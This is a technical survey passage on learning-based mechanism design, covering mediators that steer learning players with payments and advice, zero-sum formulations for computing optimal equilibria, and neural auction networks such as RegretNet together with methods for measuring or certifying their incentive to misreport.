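In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, the moderator can't fully determine the payoffs of people who always choose their best response, however many suggestions it tries. It can still learn to make suggestions that people have little reason to ignore. The bound on their total incentive to deviate grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it is also proportional to the number of possible action combinations. Ten drivers who each choose among three roads have 59,049 combinations, even in a single-step game.

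Yorulmaz and Başar study games with several stages and hidden information, where the mediator learns the players' payoffs and computes its preferred equilibrium while steering them. Unlike ReMBo, their method is proven to converge, provided that the players learn well enough to have little regret about their past choices. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, and the bound on the average payment with the eighth root. Halving the first bound therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, and halving the second takes 256 times as many. They tested the method on Stag Hunt and on Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. These games are closer in size to ReMBo's matrix games than to its 30-driver road.

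## Training the mechanism against a player who looks for profitable deviations

ReMBo's critics only estimate what a player could gain by cheating, and their estimates can lag behind changes in the mechanism or miss the later effects of a lie. The main alternative is to train an opponent that plays the game and looks for the most profitable deviation. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) showed that the best mechanism is then an optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Designers can therefore use well-developed methods, since poker programs had already beaten the best human players at games of this kind.

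### The constrained problem

Zhang and colleagues add one participant, the mediator, to a game written out as a tree of moves. The mediator can exchange messages with the players, recommend actions or, in an auction, choose the winner and the payment. A strategy $\mu$ for the mediator is therefore a mechanism, and it may be random. Each player $i$ has a direct strategy $d_i$, which is to report truthfully and follow any advice. By the revelation principle, the designer only needs to consider mechanisms under which everybody plays directly. If $u_0$ is the designer's objective, the problem is

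$$\max_{\mu}\;u_0(\mu,d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{x_i}u_i(\mu,x_i,d_{-i})\le u_i(\mu,d)\quad\text{for all } i.$$

Here $x_i$ is a strategy for the whole game. It can include a lie followed by disobedience, and the lie affects what the mediator does for the rest of the game. In ReMBo's published equations, the lie's effect disappears after one step.

Because the mediator may randomize, both the objective and the gain from any fixed deviation are linear in $\mu$. For example, choosing between two mechanisms with a fair coin gives the average of their objectives and the average of their gains. The problem is therefore a linear program, which a computer can solve directly if the game is small.

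Myerson's version of Chicken shows the constraint's effect. Suppose the mediator tells both players to yield with probability $p$, and otherwise picks one at random to push, telling each player only their own part. The players' total payoff is 8 if both yield and 6 if one pushes, so it averages $6+2p$. A player who hears "yield" and pushes anyway gains 1 if the other yields and loses 1 if the other pushes. These cases have probabilities $p$ and $(1-p)/2$, so the average gain is $(3p-1)/2$. Players will obey only if $p$ is at most one third, so the total is at most 6.67, or 3.33 each, as in Myerson's solution.

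### Putting a price on deviations

The first method is a Lagrangian relaxation like ReMBo's, with a price $\lambda$ on whatever the players could gain:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\;x}\;u_0(\mu,d)-\lambda\sum_i\big[u_i(\mu,x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(\mu,d)\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed multiplier $\lambda$ above some finite critical value $\lambda^*$ gives exactly the optimal mechanisms. In the example, the mediator's objective is $6+2p-\lambda(3p-1)$ when $p$ exceeds one third, so $\lambda^*$ is 2/3. With a smaller $\lambda$, the mediator would always tell both players to yield, even though each could gain 1 by pushing.

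For a fixed $\lambda$, the formula describes a game between the mediator and a deviator:

1. Chance decides with equal probability whether there is a deviator and, if so, which of the $n$ players it controls. The deviator learns the result, but the mediator does not.
2. They play the original game. Everyone uses their direct strategy except the player whom the deviator controls.
3. Without a deviator, the mediator receives $2u_0+2\lambda\sum_i u_i$. If the deviator controls player $i$, the mediator receives $-2\lambda n\,u_i$. The deviator always receives the opposite amount.

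The factors of 2 and $n$ offset the probabilities in the first step, so the mediator's average payoff equals the formula above. Since the mediator cannot tell whether a deviator is present, it has to use the same mechanism in every case.

The difficulty with this form is the size of the rewards. With two players and $\lambda=25$, the deviator's branch multiplies payoffs by $2\times25\times2=100$. At the best mechanism in the example, the mediator receives 346.67 on average without a deviator and −333.33 with one, which average to the true value of 6.67. A 4% error in the estimate for the deviator's branch would change this average by as much as the true value itself.

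The deviator must also choose its strategy precisely. In equilibrium at $\lambda=25$, it pushes after hearing "yield" only 2.7% of the time. The mediator would prefer to tell both players to yield every time if this rate were zero, and would never tell both to yield if it were 5%. The critical multiplier also depends on units, so halving the players' payoffs without changing the designer's objective doubles it.

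### Setting a target instead

Zhang and colleagues avoid the large multiplier by asking whether a mechanism can reach a target value $\tau$ while leaving nobody a reason to deviate. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they solve

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\lambda,\;x}\;\lambda_0\big(u_0(\mu,d)-\tau\big)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\big[u_i(\mu,x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(\mu,d)\big],$$

where the weights $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_n$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The deviator chooses these weights, so it can put everything on the mechanism's weakest point. If it picks index 0, everyone plays directly and the mediator receives $u_0-\tau$. If it picks player $i$, a coin toss decides whether it may really play for $i$. The mediator receives $-2u_i$ if it may and $2u_i$ if it may not. All rewards therefore lie between −2 and 2.

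When an honest mechanism can reach the target, the value of this game is 0. The mediator can guarantee 0 by using that mechanism, and the deviator can prevent a positive result by choosing a player and behaving honestly. When no honest mechanism can reach the target, the value is negative. A binary search then finds the highest feasible target. In the example, with the total payoff divided by 10, the mediator can reach 0.5, fails at 0.75, reaches 0.625 and fails at 0.6875, so the search converges to 0.667. Seven games locate the highest feasible target to within 0.01.

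If the program solves each game to within $\epsilon$, no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating under the resulting mechanism, and the mechanism's objective is at most $2\epsilon$ below the best possible. To get a comparable guarantee with the multiplier, the program must solve the game to within about $\epsilon/\lambda^*$. Deep reinforcement learning produces approximate solutions, so it can work with a target in cases where it would fail with a large multiplier.

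Zhang and colleagues tried both forms with policy space response oracles (PSRO), which worked with the target but not with the multiplier. They attribute the failure to the large range of rewards. In PSRO, each side keeps a list of policies and works out how best to mix them against the other side's list. It then trains a new policy against the opponent's mixture and adds it to its own list.

### Convergence guarantees

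A learner's hindsight regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best single strategy would have earned over the same rounds. This is different from the gain from cheating under a given mechanism. A no-regret learner's average hindsight regret per round shrinks to zero. If the mediator and the deviator are both no-regret learners, and the multiplier grows at a suitable rate, the average of the mediator's strategies is guaranteed to approach an optimal mechanism.

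A larger multiplier $\lambda$ reduces the players' remaining gain, which shrinks roughly as $1/\lambda$, but it also increases the rewards, which slows learning. The learning error after $T$ rounds is about $\lambda/\sqrt T$. Setting $\lambda=T^{1/4}$ makes both errors shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. With "optimistic" algorithms, which use the last round to predict the next, the error shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many. Zhang and colleagues also prove that with some algorithms the final strategy converges at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, so a designer could deploy it instead of a mixture of thousands of earlier strategies.

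The proofs assume a finite game tree, players who remember everything they have seen and done, and an explicit representation of the mediator's strategies. The designer must also know what every outcome is worth to every type of player. For communication equilibria, in which players report private information and receive advice, each round takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. When players receive advice but send no reports, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard in general. The guarantees do not extend to neural networks, because training them may not find a good response.

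### Results on benchmark games

Zhang and colleagues compared their learning method with linear programming on 23 games, the largest with 1.4 million nodes. They used the multiplier form and stored strategies in tables rather than neural networks. Each method had one hour to find an equilibrium accurate to within 1% of the game's payoff range. The learning method was often more than ten times faster, and it solved many games on which the linear program ran out of time.

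The results for communication equilibria are the most relevant to recommender mechanisms. The table shows the times for four of these games at two levels of accuracy. In the ridesharing game, two drivers compete to serve requests on a small road network.

| Game (nodes) | Linear program, 1% | Learning, 1% | Linear program, 0.1% | Learning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridesharing (6,274) | 6 min 25 s | 9 s | 7 min 30 s | 27 s |
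| Smuggler and sheriff (4,269) | 1 min 33 s | 1 min 0 s | 1 min 51 s | 10 min 8 s |
| Three-player Leduc poker (19,981) | Over an hour | 17 s | Over an hour | 1 min 15 s |
| Battleship (254,239) | Over an hour | Over an hour | Over an hour | Over an hour |

At 1% accuracy, learning was faster in 16 of the 23 games and linear programming in one, while neither method finished the other six. At 0.1%, learning was faster in 11 and linear programming in five. For communication equilibria, the extra precision makes linear programming the better choice in several of the smaller games, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does not change the results qualitatively. The reported learning times are the best from several settings, so a designer who had to find good settings first would need longer.

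### Auctions with budgets

Zhang and colleagues then designed an auction that sells one item in each of two rounds. Each of the two bidders has a total budget of 1 and values each item at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 with equal probability. Money a bidder spends on the first item is not available for the second, so even a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the other's bid, gives bidders a reason to lie.

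Using tables and a multiplier of 25, the mediator learned a mechanism that earned more than every second-price auction it was compared with. A first-price auction would earn even more only if bidders bid their true values, which they would not do. After 10,000 rounds of training, the duality gap was about 0.0004. This gap is the total that the mediator and the deviator could still gain by changing their strategies. If the critical multiplier is at most 24, the gap implies that the two bidders together could gain at most about 0.0004 by lying.

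The mechanism gave an item away 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that this can encourage bidders to use their budgets earlier, which makes the bidding more competitive, and they note that economists had recently found the same device by hand. A made-up case with one bidder shows how a free item can increase the seller's revenue. Suppose the bidder values the first item at ½ and will not know the value of the second until the next round. The best fixed price for the second item earns 0.3 on average, so selling the items separately earns 0.8. The seller could instead charge 1 for the first item and include the second for free. The second item is worth ½ on average, so the bidder is just willing to accept, and the seller earns 1. The bidder has no reason to lie about the second item's value, since it is free whatever they report.

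A four-round version, with values between 0 and 0.5 in each round, was too large for tables, so Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, to find best responses. They trained the mechanism using PSRO and the target form. It earned about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1.

This last figure is less certain because it assumes honest bidding, and PPO may have missed profitable lies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the values may therefore be inexact. Even a small missed gain could matter, since a mechanism that lets bidders gain a total of $g$ can earn up to $\lambda^*g$ more than the best honest one. If $\lambda^*$ were 20, a missed gain of 0.005 could account for the whole difference between 1 and 1.1. PSRO closely reproduced the results from the tables in the two-round auction, which supports the method, but finding the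 best lie is harder over four rounds.

### Private advice during play

Unlike ReMBo, Zhang and colleagues' mediator can give private and random advice, and can wait to give it until a player has to act. In ReMBo's version of Chicken, it could therefore choose the private rule that leaves players no reason to cheat, so solving the zero-sum game would give a mechanism at least as good. Advising during play also lets the mediator respond to disobedience, for instance by changing what it recommends to the other players.

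These advantages depend on a mediator who keeps secrets and stays in contact with the players, a requirement Guresti and colleagues wanted to avoid. Game trees also grow quickly. If 30 drivers each choose once between two lanes, there are over a billion combinations. PSRO can work from a simulator instead of a complete tree, but the largest auction Zhang and colleagues trained with it had only two bidders.

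### Steering players who are still learning

A mechanism with a good honest equilibrium may still fail if the players settle into another one. In Stag Hunt, for example, if two players have learned to hunt hare, neither has a reason to switch to stag alone, even though both would do better if they switched together. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study how a mediator can use payments and advice to move such players to the desired equilibrium. They assume only that the players have low hindsight regret and that the mediator knows the game.

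A fixed total budget is not enough to steer players away from a bad equilibrium. They can stay there except when the mediator pays to make it unprofitable, and these payments eventually exhaust the budget. The total has to grow with the number of rounds, but the average payment per round can still shrink to zero.

When players move once and simultaneously, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator offers each player a small bonus $\alpha$ for playing the target action, plus 1 if any other player does not play theirs. For example, in a Stag Hunt, both players might get 1 if they hunt stag together and 0.6 if they both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 0.7. With $\alpha=0.1$, a player who hunts stag gets 1.1 in total whatever the other does, while a player who hunts hare gets at most 0.7. Both players therefore learn to hunt stag, and the mediator then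 pays each of them only 0.1 per round.

The size of the bonus determines how quickly this works. A player loses at least $\alpha$ each time it disobeys, so a player with a total hindsight regret of about $\sqrt T$ can disobey in at most a fraction $1/(\alpha\sqrt T)$ of the rounds. The mediator's average payment is roughly $\alpha$ plus that fraction. Setting $\alpha=T^{-1/4}$ makes the two terms equal, so over 10,000 rounds the fraction of rounds with disobedience and the average payment are both around 0.1, ignoring constants.

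In games with several moves, the mediator may see only the actions that players actually take. The moves that reveal who is cooperating may be so rare that the mediator has to offer a very large bonus for making them. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on individual payments works for all such games. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds $T$, the mediator can steer players with average payments that shrink as $T^{-1/8}$. In their experiments, a limit of 8 or less was usually enough.

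Advice is necessary if the target equilibrium is random. Suppose two players each get 1 for choosing the same action and lose 1 otherwise, while a third player loses 10 whenever they match. In the equilibrium with the highest welfare, the first two choose at random, but payments that shrink to zero cannot stop them from settling on matching actions. A mediator who sends private recommendations can randomize for the players and reward them for obeying. The mediator can also use the multiplier form of the zero-sum game to compute the best equilibrium while steering. Zhang and colleagues showed this for mediators who see the players' full strategies, but left open whether it is possible in games with several moves when the mediator sees only the actions taken.

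Steering towards an outcome that is not an equilibrium costs more. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two investors and a mediator who sends public signals about whether conditions are good. They show that for some targets, signals combined with payments that shrink to zero are not enough, and the mediator has to keep paying in every round. The same is true in ReMBo's version of Chicken, where a risk-taker would need to be paid at least 1 per round to keep yielding to another risk-taker. Yorulmaz and colleagues also propose using information before the repeated game begins, so that players start closer to the target. If this raises the initial probability of the best action from 50% to 90%, their bound on the players' departures from the target falls by about 28% at a 95% confidence level. The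 improvement is a constant factor and does not change the long-run rate.

### Steering without knowing the payoffs

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how a mediator can steer players in simultaneous-move games without knowing their payoffs at the start. The mediator first learns about the payoffs by offering payments and watching how the players respond. It can learn only the differences between a player's payoffs from different actions, because adding a constant to all of them would not change the player's behavior, but those differences are enough to work out the incentives.

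By November 2026, Yorulmaz and Başar had extended this approach to games with several moves and private information, in which the mediator sees only the actions taken. Their mediator measures how much more a player's best action is worth than some other action, $a$, by offering payments for $a$. If the payment exceeds the difference, a learning player will soon choose $a$ most of the time. A payment close to the true difference leaves the player almost indifferent, so the mediator tests two payments, such as 0.25 and 0.75 when the difference could be anywhere from 0 to 1. At least one of them must be far enough from the true difference to give a clear result. In the simplest case, with one player and one move, each pair of tests narrows the range by at least a sixth.

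The mediator runs such tests in about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds, or 1,000 out of 10,000. In the remaining rounds it steers, using the latest payoff estimates in the multiplier form of the zero-sum game. This answers the question that Zhang and colleagues left open, but it requires a stronger assumption that players learn separately in each context the mediator announces, so that what they learned during a payment test does not affect how they respond to advice. This assumption might fail for a driver who had just received unusual payments for taking the back road.

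The method also takes a lot of computation in large games, because the mediator's strategy assigns a probability to every combination of the players' complete plans. Even two-player Kuhn poker, where each player has six decision points with two actions each, has 4,096 combinations. In the Stag Hunt experiments, players quickly learned to follow the advice, but the advice improved more slowly. The published curves for both games cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out the payments the mediator made while learning what the players wanted.

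## Auctions trained with a penalty on regret, and how they are checked

In 2017, eight years before ReMBo, Dütting and colleagues began training auctions with a penalty on what bidders could gain by lying. Their method was called RegretNet. An auction is an easier case than a routing app because the seller controls the outcome. Bidders can lie but cannot disobey, so there are no double deviations. It is still hard to tell whether a trained auction gives bidders a reason to lie.

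### How RegretNet represents an auction

Suppose bidder $i$ values item $j$ at $v_{ij}$ and values a set of items at the sum of their values. Each bidder submits a bid $b_{ij}$ for every item. RegretNet's allocation network turns all the bids into probabilities $z_{ij}$ that bidder $i$ receives item $j$. Its last layer applies a softmax to each item, over the bidders plus the option of leaving the item unsold, so the probabilities for each item add up to 1 and the seller never sells it twice.

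A second network sets the payments. For each bidder it returns a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays

$$p_i=\tilde p_i\sum_j z_{ij}b_{ij}.$$

An honest bidder never pays more than the expected value of what they receive, so individual rationality holds whatever the network's weights are.

No layer guarantees honest bidding in the same way. If $\tilde p_i$ were always 0.6, a bidder who was sure to win could pay less by bidding less. To reproduce a posted price of 0.5 for a single item, the payment network has to learn a fraction that falls as the bid rises. It must return 0.625 for a bid of 0.8 and 0.5 for a bid of 1, so the bidder pays 0.5 either way.

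Dütting and colleagues measure the remaining incentive to lie by each bidder's expected regret,

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{v_i'}u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i\big(v_i;v\big)\Big],$$

where $v_i$ is the bidder's true list of values and $v_i'$ a false one. The maximum is inside the expectation, as in ReMBo, so if every bidder's regret is zero, honesty is a dominant strategy, except perhaps at valuations that have no chance of occurring.

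### One training iteration

The training problem is to maximize revenue while keeping every bidder's regret at zero. RegretNet uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds two penalties to the negative of revenue:

$$\mathcal{C}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_i p_i\Big]+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{rgt}_i(\phi)+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i\mathrm{rgt}_i(\phi)\Big)^2.$$

One iteration works as follows.

1. The program takes 128 valuation profiles from a training set of 640,000. It also retrieves the best lies it found the last time it used these profiles.
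2. With the network fixed, it improves each lie by 25 steps of gradient ascent on the lying bidder's utility, $v_i'\leftarrow v_i'+\gamma\nabla_{v_i'}u_i(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i}))$.
3. It subtracts each bidder's utility from honesty from the utility of the improved lie, and averages over the 128 profiles to estimate regret.
4. With the lies fixed, which the envelope theorem permits if they are optimal, it computes the gradient of $\mathcal{C}$ and updates the weights of both networks.
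5. After every 100 batches, it raises each multiplier by $\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+\rho\,\mathrm{rgt}_i$. After every two passes through the data, it raises $\rho$ as well.

Suppose two bidders have regrets of 0.02 and 0.01, both multipliers are 5 and $\rho$ is 1. The penalty then rises at a rate of $5+0.03=5.03$ per unit of regret, nearly all of it due to the multipliers. The first bidder's multiplier then rises to 5.02, and it keeps rising until the program can no longer find a profitable lie. The multipliers can settle because an auction, unlike a public recommender in Chicken, can always reach zero regret, for example by posting fixed prices.

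Dütting and colleagues then tested the trained auctions on 10,000 new profiles, searching for profitable lies with 2,000 steps of gradient ascent from 1,000 random starting lies. Measured regret was below 0.001 in each of these three settings.

| Setting | RegretNet's revenue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One bidder, two items worth 0 to 1 each | 0.554 | 0.550, the known optimum |
| One bidder, one item worth 4 to 16 and one worth 4 to 7 | 9.734 | 9.781, the known optimum |
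| Two bidders, two items worth 0 to 1 each | 0.878 | 0.862, the best from earlier searches among honest auctions |

In the first setting, revenue is above the maximum for a truthful auction, which is possible because some regret remains. The third was the more important result at the time, since nobody knew the optimal auction for two bidders and two items. RegretNet also handled cases too large for linear programming. With two bidders and three items, a linear program that allowed only five values per item had about four million constraints and took 69 hours, while RegretNet took nine hours. Rounding real bids to those five values also left a regret of 0.019.

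### A penalty without a schedule

RegretNet's results depend heavily on how quickly the penalties grow. *Auction learning as a two-player game* reports that a penalty schedule tuned for one bidder and two items produced revenue of 4.77 when applied to five bidders and ten items, compared with 6.75 under the schedule made for that setting. Ten separate, simple textbook auctions with a reserve price of 0.5 would have earned about 6.72, much more than the badly tuned network.

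The changing penalties also make it unclear which of two imperfect auctions is better. Suppose one earns 1.01 with a regret of 0.02 and another earns 1.00 with a regret of 0.01. For a single bidder, a result credited to Nisan answers the question. Any auction with revenue $P$ and regret $R$ can be turned into an honest one that earns at least

$$\big(\sqrt P-\sqrt R\big)^2.$$

The seller offers every combination of items and price that the auction could produce, at a discount of $\delta$, and lets the bidder choose. For example, suppose the original auction sells the item for 0.50 to a bidder who values it at 0.55, but a lie would give the bidder a 10% chance of getting it for free. The bidder gains 0.05 by being honest and 0.055 by lying, so a regret of only 0.005 is enough to cost the seller the whole 0.50. With a 10% discount, the item costs 0.45 and buying it gains the bidder 0.10. The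 free option has no price to reduce, so it is still worth only 0.055, and the bidder buys the item.

In general, let $p$ be the bidder's original price, $r$ their regret and $p'$ the original price of the option they choose. Before the discount, that option was better than the honest one by at most $r$. The discount raises the bidder's utility by $\delta p'$ for the chosen option and by $\delta p$ for the honest one. The bidder therefore chooses it only if $r+\delta p'\ge\delta p$, so $p'$ is at least $p-r/\delta$. Average revenue is then at least $(1-\delta)(P-R/\delta)$, and setting $\delta=\sqrt{R/P}$ gives the formula above. The guaranteed revenue is 0.75 for the first auction in the comparison and 0.81 for the second, so the second is better by this measure.

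ALGnet, the network introduced in that paper, minimizes $-(\sqrt P-\sqrt R)+R$. The last term was included because it sped up training. With revenue of 1, this loss weighs regret 12 times as heavily as revenue when regret is 0.01, and 102 times as heavily when it is 0.0001. So the weight on regret grows as training reduces regret, without a schedule. Because the loss function stays the same, training becomes a game with fixed payoffs between the auctioneer and the misreporter, the second network that predicts the best lies. The game isn't zero-sum, because the auctioneer's loss also depends on revenue.

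However, the formula requires the true regret, and ALGnet has only the regret that its misreporter finds. In 2020 it was also not known whether the formula holds for several bidders, except under the weaker Bayesian standard of honesty. If several bidders chose freely from discounted lists, two could choose the same item.

### New networks and more complicated bids

Another way to avoid tuning penalties is to specify how much regret is acceptable. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, call this the regret budget. Their network, RegretFormer, also uses attention layers, which update the numbers for each bidder and item using a weighted average of the numbers for the others. These layers let one network handle auctions with different numbers of bidders and items. RegretFormer consistently earned more than RegretNet. But a budget limits only the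 regret that the search finds, and You and colleagues later showed that RegretFormer's original test had missed nearly all of the network's regret.

CITransNet, also from 2022, uses attention to account for public information about the bidders and items. In an advertising auction, this could include the advertiser's industry and the position of the ad on the page. The network can then learn different rules for different contexts, instead of treating every auction as a draw from the same distribution.

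*Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) extended the method to bidders who value combinations of items. An airline, for example, may want a landing slot only if it also gets a takeoff slot. Each bidder bids on every possible bundle, which means 31 bids with five items and 1,023 with ten. The most successful of the paper's three networks, CAGraph, links any two bids that cannot both win and passes information along these links. In tests with two bidders of unequal strength and five items, it earned 12.12, compared with 6.99 for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which gives bidders no reason to misreport their values and maximizes welfare but not revenue.

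CAGraph's result in a simpler setting shows why such figures need care. With two bidders and two items, each worth 0 to 1 with no bonus for combinations, CAGraph earned 1.111, or 27% more than RegretNet, but its measured regret was 0.008 per bidder, compared with RegretNet's 0.001. The training loss can favor higher revenue even when regret rises. The loss is regret times a weight, minus $\ln(1+\text{revenue})$, and the published update rule limits the weight to 5. Moving from RegretNet's figures to CAGraph's therefore lowers the revenue part of the loss by 0.117 and raises the penalty by at most 0.035.

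If the one-bidder formula also held for two bidders, the guarantees would be 0.86 for CAGraph and 0.80 for RegretNet, so the exchange would still look worthwhile. But RegretNet would have the higher guarantee if its reported regret were accurate and CAGraph's true regret were above 0.013 per bidder. An error of that size is quite possible, given how much regret You and colleagues found in other networks.

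Pham and colleagues also describe how the auction they tested can differ from the one a seller would run. Their networks return a probability for each bundle, but some sets of these probabilities don't match any real lottery. With three items and a bundle for each pair, a network can sell each bundle with probability ½ without overselling any item on average. But any two bundles share an item, so a real lottery can sell only one bundle at a time, and the probabilities would have to add up to at most 1 instead of 1.5.

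This problem did not arise in a case study of airport slots in Washington, which used estimated values for four airlines. Lotteries there matched the network's probabilities almost exactly. Expected revenue was about \$390,000, compared with \$140,000 for VCG. But in some draws nobody won and the seller got nothing. Redrawing until somebody won raised average revenue to \$536,000, but Pham and colleagues did not test whether honesty was still optimal under this rule.

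Redrawing can give bidders a strong reason to lie. Suppose a single bidder values an item at 1. An honest bid always wins at a price of 0.60, and a low bid wins 30% of the time at a price of 0.10. The bidder gains 0.40 by bidding honestly and an average of 0.27 by bidding low. If the seller redraws until somebody wins, the low bid always wins and the bidder gains 0.90.

### What a search for lies can miss

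The regret figures for RegretNet and its successors come from searches, so they are only lower bounds on the true gain from misreporting for the profiles tested. If a figure stops rising as the search gets longer, that is some evidence that it is close to the true gain, but the search may also be stuck at a local maximum.

Even a perfect search would cover only the valuation profiles in the test. If a flaw affects one profile in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random profiles has about a 90% chance of missing it. In their survey of automated mechanism design, Curry and colleagues warn that very large violations may affect only a tiny share of types and go unmeasured. They add that a small gain from lying may be enough to make bidders change their bids by much more than that gain, as in the example where a regret of 0.005 cost the seller 0.50.

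Dütting and colleagues proved that, with enough training profiles, average regret on new profiles will be close to average regret on the training set. The theorem addresses the sampling problem but not the search problem, because it assumes that regret on the training set is calculated using the best possible lies.

### Guarantees from samples

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, give a guarantee for every type of bidder instead of an average over types. They estimate the smallest $\gamma$ such that no bidder of any type can gain more than $\gamma$ by lying. The gain is averaged over the other bidders' types, so this is an approximate form of Bayesian incentive compatibility. They do not attempt the same for dominant strategies, because that standard covers every combination of bids, including rare ones that may not appear in the samples.

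The method draws $N$ samples of the other bidders' types. For each pair of a true type and a false report, it computes the average gain over the samples, and it takes the largest. If utilities lie between −1 and 1 and there are $n$ bidders, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true $\gamma$ exceeds this estimate by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}},$$

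where $d$, the pseudo-dimension, measures how complicated the utility functions are. With two bidders, $d=10$ and 95% confidence, 10,000 samples give a margin of 0.28 and a million give 0.035. A margin of 0.001, the size of the regrets that RegretNet reports, would take about two billion samples. A neural network with thousands of weights could have a much higher $d$ and need many more.

The program also cannot try every pair of types if values are continuous, so it tries the points of a grid. The grid can miss profitable lies because a bidder's utility jumps when their bid passes a rival's. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a bidder who values an item at 1 in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. An honest bid of 1 gains nothing. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best lie gains almost 0.30 on average, while the best bid on a grid with a spacing of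 0.25 gains 0.25. If the rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 gains almost 0.15, but no bid on the grid gains anything.

They therefore prove that such jumps are usually spread out enough in standard auctions, provided the bidders' values are not too concentrated. They apply the method to formats such as first-price auctions and the auctions that search engines use to sell ads. They do not apply it to neural networks, and the grid would limit its use in auctions with many items. With a grid spacing of 0.1, two items give 121 possible types, or about 15,000 pairs of a true type and a report. Ten items give about $7\times10^{20}$ pairs.

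### Exact certificates for small networks

A different method finds the best lie for a given profile and proves that no better one exists. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from research on image classifiers, where it can prove that no small change to an image would fool the network.

The method works because many networks are built from linear pieces. A common unit, the ReLU, returns $y=\max(0,x)$. If the unit's input $x$ is known to lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, an integer program can represent it exactly with one variable $\beta$ that must be 0 or 1:

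$$y\ge0,\quad y\ge x,\quad y\le u\beta,\quad y\le x-l(1-\beta).$$

The constraints force $y=x$ when $\beta$ is 1 and $y=0$ when $\beta$ is 0. Writing such constraints for every unit turns the whole auction into an integer program whose variables include the bidder's report. A solver then maximizes the bidder's utility over all reports. Unlike gradient ascent, the solver keeps an upper bound on the utility any report could give, and it stops when the best report it has found reaches that bound.

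RegretNet does not fit this form, so Curry and colleagues replaced its softmax with sparsemax, which also returns probabilities but is piecewise linear. For two scores of 1 and 0.2, sparsemax gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The payment rule was harder to adapt because it multiplies the bids by the allocation and the payment fraction. They either used a slower solver that can handle products or let the network choose payments directly, with a penalty for charging bidders too much. The second option gives up RegretNet's guarantee of individual rationality.

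The table gives results for the networks trained with an extra term that makes more ReLUs stay on or off whatever the bids, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. For two bidders, it shows the first bidder's regret.

| Bidders and items | Payment rule | Regret found by search | Certified regret | Average time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | RegretNet's guarantee | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7.2 s |
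| 1 and 2 | Penalty only | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.03 s |
| 2 and 2 | RegretNet's guarantee | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 s |
| 2 and 2 | Penalty only | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 s |

Across all their networks, 1,000 steps of gradient ascent found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret, so the search underestimated regret by less than a factor of two in these small auctions. You and colleagues found a much larger error with three bidders and ten items. The difference suggests that the search becomes less accurate as auctions grow, although the networks and tests also differed.

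Each certificate accounts for every lie one bidder could tell, but only at one valuation profile, so average certified regret still depends on which profiles the designer tests. Certifying both bidders at 10,000 profiles would take about 37 hours at the speeds Curry and colleagues report for the two-bidder network with RegretNet's payment rule. To cover all profiles at once, the solver would also have to treat the true values as unknowns, so utility would contain products of those values and the allocation.

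Curry and colleagues tested how solving time grows in auctions with up to three bidders and three items, using the version without guaranteed individual rationality. Each ReLU that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. RegretNet could already learn auctions with five bidders and ten items in 2019, which are far larger than those they tested.

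### Looking inside a trained auction

*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examines what a trained auction computes between the bids and the outcome. The auction is a CITransNet for two bidders and five items. One of its inner layers describes each bidder-item pair with 64 numbers, but a single number may reflect several things at once, such as the strength of the competition and how much the bidder will pay.

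A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate such mixtures. It learns a long list of features and rebuilds each set of inner numbers from a few of them. Here it had 512 features, and at most 32 could be active for any pair. When Kong and colleagues ran the auction on the rebuilt numbers instead of the originals, total payments differed by only about 0.0005 on average.

They asked a language model to describe each feature and to choose an economic outcome that the feature seemed to track, such as revenue or the share of an item's value that the bidder pays. A separate session of the model then used the descriptions to predict when the features would be active. When it predicted activity, it was right 63% of the time, and it identified 67% of the active cases. Random guessing would score about 50% on both, so the descriptions are somewhat informative but often wrong.

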